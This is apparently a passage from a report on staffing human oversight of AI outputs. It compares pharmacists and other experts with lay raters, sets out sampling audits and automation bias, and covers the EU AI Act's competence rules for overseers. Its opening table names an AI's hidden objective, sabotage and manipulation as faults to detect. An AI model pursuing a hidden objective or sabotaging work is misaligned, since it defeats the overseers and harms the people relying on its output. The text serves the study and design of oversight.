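| Manipulation or everyday danger | Lay raters, before they see an AI verdict | The full conversation or plan | A machine-learning expert, if the sabotage may be technical |
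| Hidden objective | A machine-learning expert | Training data and many outputs | A domain expert, to judge whether the pattern is harmful |
| Wrong goal | The people the system is for | The result in use | A machine-learning expert, to trace the cause |

Cost matters most where lay raters can do part of the job. An attorney at $400 an hour costs about as much as 27 lay raters at $15. The lay raters are good value for looking up citations, which they can divide among themselves, but not for judging which decisions bind a court. An expert's checklist is often a sensible compromise. For example, a pharmacist who spends an hour listing the dangers of common painkillers can help lay raters check thousands of answers better.

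Access can be harder to provide than expertise. A machine-learning expert who can see only a chatbot's answers may be little better than a patient user at finding a hidden objective. But giving outsiders training data raises secrecy and privacy problems, so a developer may have to choose between a well-informed auditor on its own staff and an independent one who sees less.

However the checking is divided, an expert should also check a random sample of the outputs that everyone else has approved. Otherwise nobody learns about faults that all the other checks miss. Suppose a clinic sends out 10,000 AI-drafted answers and a pharmacist needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 500 hours, but checking a random 300 would take 15. If she found six faulty answers, the clinic could estimate that about 200 of the 10,000 were faulty, with a plausible range of roughly 75 to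 430. The real number would be higher if she missed some.

The order of the checks matters too. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing them the AI's, but doctors who judged heart sounds this way often abandoned right answers after seeing the AI's. It may be safer to record the first judgement and send any disagreement to someone else than to ask the same person to reconsider.

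### The competence that European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will regulate who oversees some AI systems. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions and override the system. Article 14 also mentions automation bias.

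These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to choose competent overseers falls on organisations, so it would not cover the daughter's use of a chatbot at home.

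The Act does not set an exam or a minimum catch rate, so organisations will have to decide what competence means. An employer could plant a few errors of each important type and see which ones its overseers find. It could learn more this way than from a diploma or a course on automation bias. Those would be easy to document, but many of the doctors and programmers who missed errors in experiments were well qualified.

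For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This will help catch careless mistakes, but it will help much less with errors that both people are likely to make.

### More experts or better-assisted non-experts

The reason to pay more experts is that their knowledge doesn't depend on the model. A pharmacist knows about warfarin whether or not the chatbot mentions it. The assisted raters in Shi and colleagues' study got much of their knowledge from the model they were supposed to check, and they lost it where they needed it to catch the model's errors. If assisted people score no higher than the model, as happened with the fairness questions, the developer could save money by using the model alone.

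But experts are scarce, and each knows only a small area. They also follow bad advice from machines, as the radiologists did, so hiring experts does not stop AI assistance from misleading overseers. On some tasks models already outperform specialists, who then need help checking the models' work, as lay people do.

The disappointing results from two forms of assistance also don't settle whether AI can help non-experts. CriticGPT helped contractors report more serious bugs, but also led them to report more imaginary ones. Showing people evidence instead of verdicts looks promising, and lay people's own judgement was useful on dangerous robot tasks and honest trading reports.

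For a clinic sending out medication advice now, a pharmacist is a better choice than a non-expert with AI assistance. Assisted non-experts should take over such work only when the assistance helps them catch more of the answers that the assisting model gets wrong, without causing many false alarms. Testing this requires reliable reference labels, which for medication have to come from pharmacists. Developers who hope to need fewer experts later therefore have good reason to hire more now, while experts can still tell when the model is wrong.
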